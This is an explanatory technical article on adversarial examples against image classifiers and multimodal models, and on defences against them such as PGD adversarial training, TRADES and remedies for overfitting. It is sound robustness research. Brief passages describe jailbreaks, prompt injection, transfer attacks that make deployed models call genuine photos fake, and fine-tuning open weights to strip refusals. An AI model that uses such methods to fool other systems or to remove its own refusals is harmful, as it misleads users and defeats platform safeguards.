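# Defences against adversarial examples: adversarial training, detection, and attackers who hold the model's weights

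## What an adversarial example is, and what a defence must withstand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly. In the standard case, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount most people would not notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Spam filters, malware scanners, face-recognition systems and chatbots that describe pictures have the same weakness.

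There are two main kinds of defence. A developer can change how the model learns, usually through adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and add a detector, a component that rejects inputs it classifies as attacks. A similar defence for language models is a guard model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Researchers have worked on these ideas for more than a decade without solving the problem. A defence's effectiveness depends heavily on what the attacker can do, so calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

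### Some terms

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the input is 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The classifier uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn the input into a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. The loss is a single number that measures how far the scores are from the right answer, so a confident mistake has a high loss.

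The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each of the input's 3,072 numbers. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. A developer trains a model by using the gradient with respect to the weights to change them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker uses the same software but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

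The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A common budget for images lets each brightness value change by at most 8/255 of the full range, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. This "max-norm" limit caps the largest single change, regardless of how many values change. It is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would still see the same picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a limit of this kind in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left better measures of visual similarity to later research.

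Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget, so a better attack can lower a model's robust accuracy even if the model has not changed.

### The first demonstrations

The early work came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that flag malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Their attack only added keywords, because deleting content could break a PDF. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. The attack worked nearly as well when it was built using a stand-in classifier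 trained on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target.

Neural networks looked much safer in the same experiment, partly because the attack stalled. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so it had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless files, the attack made progress again. An attack may fail only because it is weak, so serious tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

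Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and brought the problem to deep image classifiers. They found a barely visible adversarial change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, 51% of images were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but 0% were after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. Images made to fool one network often transferred, meaning that they also fooled another, though the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

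### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains, using only multiplication, why a tiny crafted change can have more effect than a large random one.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks between two labels by whether the score is above zero. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and an attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can lower the score by decreasing the inputs with positive weights and increasing those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by about 0.96. A picture that originally scored 0.5 would then score about -0.46 and get the other label.

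If every input instead moves by the same 8/255 but goes up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical net shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than when the changes are aligned. That ratio is the square root of 3,072, because the total effect of aligned changes grows with the number of inputs, while that of random changes grows only with its square root. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388. Testing a model on noisy images therefore gives very little evidence of how it will do against an attacker.

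Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to carry over, and the success of their attack seemed to support them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that networks bend significantly more along the attack direction than along a random one, which is evidence against this part of the explanation. The arithmetic still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

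### One step, then many

The attack that came out of this argument is the fast gradient sign method. With x for the input, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and L for the loss, the altered input is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a generous budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

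For a linear score, this single step is the worst change the budget allows. In a deep network the slopes change as soon as the input moves, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones:

1. Start from the original image, or better, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
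4. Put back any value that has strayed too far. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that began at brightness 100 may not pass 108. This is the "projection".
5. Clip every value to the range a real image can have, so that a pixel that began at 252 stops at 255.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then try again from other random starts and keep the most damaging result.

Biggio and colleagues had already used projected gradient descent (PGD), a loop of gradient steps and projections, but Mądry and colleagues made the case for it as a standard test. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could still be rare points with much higher loss that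 gradient steps do not reach. Adversarial training also uses PGD, first to find inputs that maximise the model's loss and then to train the model to minimise its loss on them.

### Language models have no small budget

Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot raise a word by 8/255 as they could a pixel's brightness. Gradients can still guide the attack. Biggio and colleagues faced the same difficulty with whole-number keyword counts, and they chose the permitted change that best aligned with the gradient.

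The bigger difference is in what the attacker may change. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user who writes it has nobody to hide it from, so it can be a page of strange instructions or a long invented story. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which makes the model act against its user's wishes. The planted text may need to escape the user's notice, but it doesn't need to resemble a harmless original. In both cases, the attacker can use more or less anything that fits into the model's input.

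That makes the problem less well defined than it is for images, because there is no small neighbourhood around each input to train on or prove things about. There is often no single correct label either, so someone has to judge whether an output broke the rules. Instead of robust accuracy, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack achieves its goal. These two rates can differ enormously if the attacker gets many attempts per target.

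### Altered images still work in 2026

Much larger models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, within a budget of 8/255. They ran ordinary PGD on CLIP models, which are public models that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers, to move each photograph's numbers towards those for the words "fake news". They did not use the weights of the models they meant to fool.

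They then asked six deployed multimodal models, which take both images and text, whether the pictures were authentic, five times per picture. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of the trials, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5% each, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

Unlike in a jailbreak, the model still follows its rules but misidentifies what the picture shows, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help. The attack also has limits. In a separate test on photographs of public figures, attempts to make the models name a chosen wrong person almost always failed at a perturbation size of 4/255. Pictures of prominently lettered medicine boxes required 32/255. Zhang and colleagues also concede that an attentive viewer could spot some of the changes.

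Newer attacks do better. The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 77.1% success across ten leading multimodal models, and longer reasoning did not reliably protect them. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested five newer commercial models at the looser budget of 16/255 and reported an average success rate of 66.7%.

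### Three levels of access

With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but not the weights. Nie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. In a query-based attack, the attacker probes the target repeatedly and learns from its outputs. In a transfer-based attack, like the three just described, the attacker builds the altered input on a public model and then sends it to the target. Keeping weights secret therefore helps less than one might expect, and limiting queries does little against transfer-based attacks, which need hardly any.

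With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, while the defender still runs the model. Researchers study this case mainly to test systems against the strongest attacker, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It also arises in practice, for example when a company builds its service on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can then study an identical copy, but the company still runs its own copy behind filters and can log requests, close accounts and replace the model.

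At the third level, weight control, the attacker has a copy of the weights and can run and change it freely. The filters, logs and account limits no longer apply, and the attacker can remove a language model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of data. How much this matters depends on the harm. Altering a private copy is enough for someone who wants dangerous help from a language model, but it doesn't help someone trying to get a picture past a platform's moderation system, because the platform uses its own copy to judge the picture.

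### What a defender has to decide first

Biggio and colleagues described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and the NIST taxonomy still uses much the same headings. In practice they turn into questions like these:

- Does the attacker need one particular wrong answer, or will any do? When Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten public figures, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the attacker's choice in only 22% to 54%.
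- What can the attacker actually alter? It may be the pixels of an uploaded file, or only a physical object in front of a camera, a distinction that Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, use to sort attacks on robots and vehicles. It may be any text at all.
- Which of the three levels of access does the attacker have, and could that change? Once weights have leaked or been released, the defender can't take them back.
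- How many tries does the attacker get, and would anyone notice the failures? A defence that stops 95% of attempts sounds strong, but if the attempts are independent, 14 of them give the attacker a better than even chance.
- What can the defender afford in computing cost, lost clean accuracy and false alarms? A detector that wrongly rejects 0.5% of harmless inputs turns away 5,000 out of every million.

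## How to train a classifier on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds a step before each weight update in ordinary training. The developer alters the current batch of training images to make the model misclassify them, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. The attack has to use the model's current weights. If the developer made a fixed set of adversarial examples at the start, the model would learn to handle those, but an attacker could still compute new ones.

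### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has altered each image as damagingly as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change δ that raises the loss most. The max-norm limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value can change by more than ε. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. E is the average over images x and their labels y.

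If the inner maximum were close to zero for some image, no change within the budget could fool the model on it. In practice, training uses PGD to search for the maximum, so a low training loss means only that PGD found no change that fools the model.

To update the weights, the developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, but changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the developer can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient there. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

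### The training loop

In the pseudocode below, K is the number of attack steps, α is the size of each step and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update. An epoch is one pass over the training images.

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:                     # attack; weights stay fixed
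            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
            δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x       # keep a valid image
        h = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ = θ − η · h                       # learn; images stay fixed
    attack held-out images with PGD and record robust accuracy
    if it is the best so far, save θ
return the saved θ
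```

Without the inner loop, and with δ set to zero, this is ordinary training.

### One update by hand

A logistic model is small enough to work through on paper. It is a linear classifier that gives label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score. When the correct label is +1, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and one training update adds η · p · x to the weights, where p is the probability the model gave to the wrong label.

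Suppose the input is (1, 0.1), the correct label is +1, the weights are (1, 1), the learning rate is 1 and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the most damaging change lowers both features by 0.2.

| | Ordinary update | Adversarial update |
|---|---|---|
| Input used | (1, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.1) |
| Score | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the wrong label | 0.250 | 0.332 |
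| Change to the weights | (+0.250, +0.025) | (+0.265, −0.033) |
| New weights | (1.250, 1.025) | (1.265, 0.967) |

The ordinary update raises both weights, because both features were positive in an example labelled +1. The adversarial update lowers the second weight, because the second feature was only 0.1 and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make it negative, so that it counts against the correct label. The first feature stays positive whatever the attacker does, so its weight still grows. Repeating the adversarial update on this example many times would move the second weight towards zero, and the model would stop relying on a feature that the attacker controls.

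Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the attack lowers a linear model's score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which in this example is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Adversarial training of such a model therefore amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from the correct label's score on every example. This resembles L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. But the adversarial penalty fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, while the weight decay penalty remains. In their experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well, but weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept a network's error on the training set above 5%.

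### Choosing the settings

The budget should come from the threat model. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually train and test at 8/255. Raising the budget makes the task harder and, past some point, meaningless. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into uniform grey.

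A model also needs enough capacity for the perturbation budget it is trained on. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images. Separating the neighbourhoods around images takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images alone.

The right number of steps depends on their size, because the attack must be able to cross the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, enough to move a pixel by 14/255 in total within a budget of 8/255. Ten steps of 2/255 later became common. Restarting the attack several times per batch wastes computation during training, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch. Restarts matter more when testing the finished model.

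The remaining settings are close to those of ordinary training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty adversarial training methods under one recipe: 100 epochs, batches of 128 images, a learning rate that starts at 0.1, and random crops and mirror images to add variety. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them with ten-step PGD after each epoch, and kept the weights with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide for this choice. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that their model's error on unaltered held-out digits had levelled off while its error on attacked ones was still changing, so they used the error on attacked digits to decide when to stop training.

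### From one attack step to several

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but their attack needed a computationally intensive optimisation for each image. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, which made it practical to attack every batch. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones.

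On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut one type of network's error rate under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on unmodified images also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a first experiment. As a control, networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured robustness with the same single-step attack they had trained on, so their results didn't show whether the networks could resist other attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at larger budgets had no robustness against PGD. A single-step attack produces a very restricted set of altered images, and the network can overfit to them. The attack also uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change can reveal the label, a problem known as label leaking. At small budgets,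 the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same change as PGD, in which case single-step training is reasonable.

Their solution was to train on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, with a widened network and a budget of 8/255, they reported:

| Attack on the PGD-trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

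The same network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy fell from 50.0% against seven steps to 45.8% against twenty, which shows why the test attack should be stronger than the training attack. Still, most of the robustness to seven steps carried over to twenty, unlike robustness to one step, which had not carried over to several.

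### TRADES

PGD training asks for the correct label on the attacked image and gives the developer no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a change within the budget to push them across.

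Reducing one of these two errors can increase the other. In a simple example, inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates between two values over stretches as long as the attacker's budget. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. Real photographs are not distributed like this, so the example proves only that such a trade-off is possible.

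Their method, TRADES, has one term in its loss for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for the clean image and f(x′) is the list for the attacked one. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the two lists, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. D measures that difference and is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The attack therefore searches for the image that maximises D, whatever the correct label is. It can't start from the clean image, because D and its gradient are both zero there, so TRADES first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

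The number β sets the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different values and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

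Another benefit is that the second term, the KL term, doesn't use the label y, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a combined loss that applies the KL term to both labelled and unlabelled images. For the first term, an ordinary classifier supplies labels for the unlabelled images.

With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under a similar attack. Much of this difference came from when each team stopped training, rather than from the loss function.

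### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually train for as long as they like, because test accuracy keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that prolonged adversarial training substantially reduces robust accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network reached 56.8% robust test accuracy shortly after the first scheduled learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, but fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

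They called this robust overfitting. In the logs, the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling while robust accuracy on held-out images peaks and then slides over many epochs. A developer who watches only the training loss will think the run is going well. The same thing happened on other datasets:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
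| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Its best published result came from a copy of the weights saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They also stopped plain PGD training early, with the same architecture and test attack, and got 57.7%, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES. TRADES still lets users set the trade-off and train on unlabelled images, but in this comparison its loss function produced no clear gain in robustness.

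Using the test set to choose the best checkpoint is a form of cheating. Rice and colleagues checked how much this mattered by choosing with 1,000 held-out training images instead. With a smaller network, the chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, and the best checkpoint of the run had 53.3%. Early stopping therefore works almost as well without the test set, though it requires setting aside some training images and running attacks on them.

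Other standard remedies for overfitting helped less. The best L2 weight decay setting ended at 44.8% robust accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 50.9%. A gentler learning-rate schedule only made the decline smoother. Larger networks were more robust overall but still got worse with too much training.

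Weight averaging has since become a standard part of the recipe. The developer keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current weights

With these numbers, the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The developer tests and releases the averaged weights. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, adding averaging to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for testing robust accuracy, from 44.3% to 50.5%. It added about 1% to training time and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%.

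### More images, collected or generated

Rice and colleagues found one addition that clearly beat early stopping alone. They had an ordinary classifier label 500,000 extra images, then included those images in adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose to 59.8% at the best checkpoint, but it varied a lot between epochs and averaged only 52.9% over the last few, so they still needed early stopping to benefit from the extra images.

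In later recipes, the developer trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic images, and uses it to generate as many extra examples of each class as the computing budget allows. The usual adversarial training loop then runs on these images. A classifier trained on millions of different images is less likely to memorise how to resist attacks on a particular 50,000.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) tested this with 20 million generated images. Without them, the best checkpoint came near epoch 86 of 400. Adding them moved it to the end of training, and early stopping then made little difference. Short runs with the generated images ended before the model had learned enough from the data.

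Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took this furthest in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using up to 300 million generated images. Their recipe combines most of the techniques above: ten attack steps of 2/255, the TRADES loss with β = 5, weight averaging, and label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. They also compared image generators of different quality and found that poorer images contributed less, so a developer can't make up for a bad generator just by sampling more from it.

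Generated images complicate comparisons between training methods. Pan and Yao excluded them from their benchmark, partly because a method may look better only because it used more data. They also warn that a very large set of generated images can make the distinction between training and test images less clear and make robustness look higher than it is.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting develops gradually, but training with a single attack step can fail much faster. The reason took years to find because the usual training metrics look normal throughout.

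Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived single-step training by starting each attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They got the idea from an earlier method called "free" adversarial training. That method replays each batch several times, uses one gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. A perturbation computed for one batch isn't tailored to the images in the next, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came from starting with a nonzero perturbation.

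They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD and ten random starts per image:

| Single-step training with a budget of 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

In both failed settings, the model trains only on images in which every pixel has changed by exactly 8/255, up or down, the most the budget allows. A full step from the original image produces this change directly, and a step of 16/255 from a random start produces it once the attack clips the result to the budget. The two successful settings also produce smaller changes.

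Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded it by saving the weights every 25 to 100 batches. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and most of the drop happened within 75 batches. Accuracy under the single-step training attack stayed high, and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

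Pan counts a model as collapsed when its PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while its accuracy under the single-step attack remains above 30%. A developer can check any training log against this definition, but the PGD test has to be strong enough to detect the collapse. Measured with three PGD steps of 2/255, robust accuracy rose to 86%, while the ten-step test showed the model collapsing.

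After the collapse, the training attack no longer points in a useful direction. Pan measured the agreement between its direction and PGD's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and found that it fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The model is then effectively training on harmless images, which explains why its clean accuracy improves.

There are several accounts of why this happens. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed model and found that the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about 70% of its value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to restore robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern the model has learned to respond to regardless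 of the rest of the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model forgets features shared by several classes, and proposes this as a cause of robust overfitting too. These accounts describe different aspects of the collapse and could all be true, but none has yet produced a remedy that works for every single-step method.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes one remedy, N-FGSM, which uses stronger starting noise and skips the clipping. *SORA* (2026) surveys other methods that adapt the step size, reuse perturbations from earlier in training, or penalise the model for behaving abnormally on attacked images. GradAlign penalises gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs, which works but takes away most of the time saved.

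Pan's own remedy uses the averaged weights. After each epoch, the developer compares PGD accuracy on held-out images with its best value so far. If accuracy has fallen by more than 8 points, they replace the current weights with the average and continue training. The final robustness depends heavily on this threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack score of 50.6%. With 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

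Pan tested this on a single-step method that collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, but Pan notes that this result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset did not prevent collapse in the original single-step method, whose average eventually drifts along with the weights. One run without the reset kept a high PGD score on held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test set, so a developer still needs to test the final model with a stronger attack.

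### The cost in computing, and what has changed by 2026

Almost all the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack. Ordinary training calculates one gradient per batch, and PGD training with K steps calculates K more. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for ten-step training at nine times that of ordinary training, rather than eleven, probably because the attack steps can skip the gradients for the weights. Single-step training takes about twice as much computation per epoch as ordinary training, according to Wong and colleagues.

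General improvements to training can save as much time as a faster attack. Madry and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 run took about 83 hours. Wong and colleagues ran seven-step PGD training in 69 minutes, on a different network, by using fewer epochs, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Their single-step method took 12 minutes. Under the same accelerated settings, PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy and the best single-step version reached 46.1%, although Wong and colleagues described the two methods as equally effective.

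By 2026, that gap had nearly closed on small benchmarks. Pan and Yao's results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs with the same small network and no extra data, include:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, start at the original image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Single step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Single step with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
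| Single step with LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The single-step methods all use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row. The first row is well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the best checkpoint from each run, which came before any collapse. LIET, a 2025 method designed to limit how much label information leaks into the perturbation, comes within half a point of PGD in little more than a third of the time. Pan and Yao helped invent LIET, but they publish the benchmark's code for others to check. Pan's later method with the reset scored 50.5% in about an hour.

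Fast methods remain less dependable than PGD. One of them, NuAT, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging scored 26.9%. Another, SSAT, scored 51.5% on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. A developer who uses a single-step method should spend some of the time it saves on repeated runs and a stronger final test.

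## What adversarial training gains and what it costs

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can raise a classifier's accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 75%. But the classifier then makes more mistakes on ordinary images, and its protection covers little beyond the kind and size of change it trained on. Adversarial training is therefore worth using when people attack a system often or a successful attack does serious damage, but it mostly adds errors to a system that is rarely attacked.

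### The gap to ordinary models

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that an ordinary classifier would have reached. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel subtracted an ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's clean accuracy on the same dataset. Each robust model was compared with several ordinary ones, including the best ever published and, where possible, one with the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy.

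| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, max-norm 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

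An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to an image's brightness values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value, which helps explain why training for robustness to it reduces accuracy on clean images less.

Adversarially trained models lose an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points of accuracy on unmodified images compared with ordinarily trained models of matched architecture, depending on the test. The top of that range is probably too high. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related network instead. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the reported gap implies that the related network scored 95.34%, which is its score on the much easier CIFAR-10. A similar network scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Exact matches alone give a range of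 4.0 to 14.0 points. On ImageNet, the loss may be underestimated, because the accuracies for ordinarily trained models come from an older training recipe that newer ones beat.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how many inputs are attacked and how much damage the mistakes do. For a rough estimate, suppose the ordinary model fails on every attacked input and all mistakes do equal damage. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers send more than about 7% of the inputs. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the threshold is about 32%. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to about 0.8%. A detector would avoid the loss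 of clean accuracy on the inputs it lets through, but detecting attacked inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them.

### The best result so far

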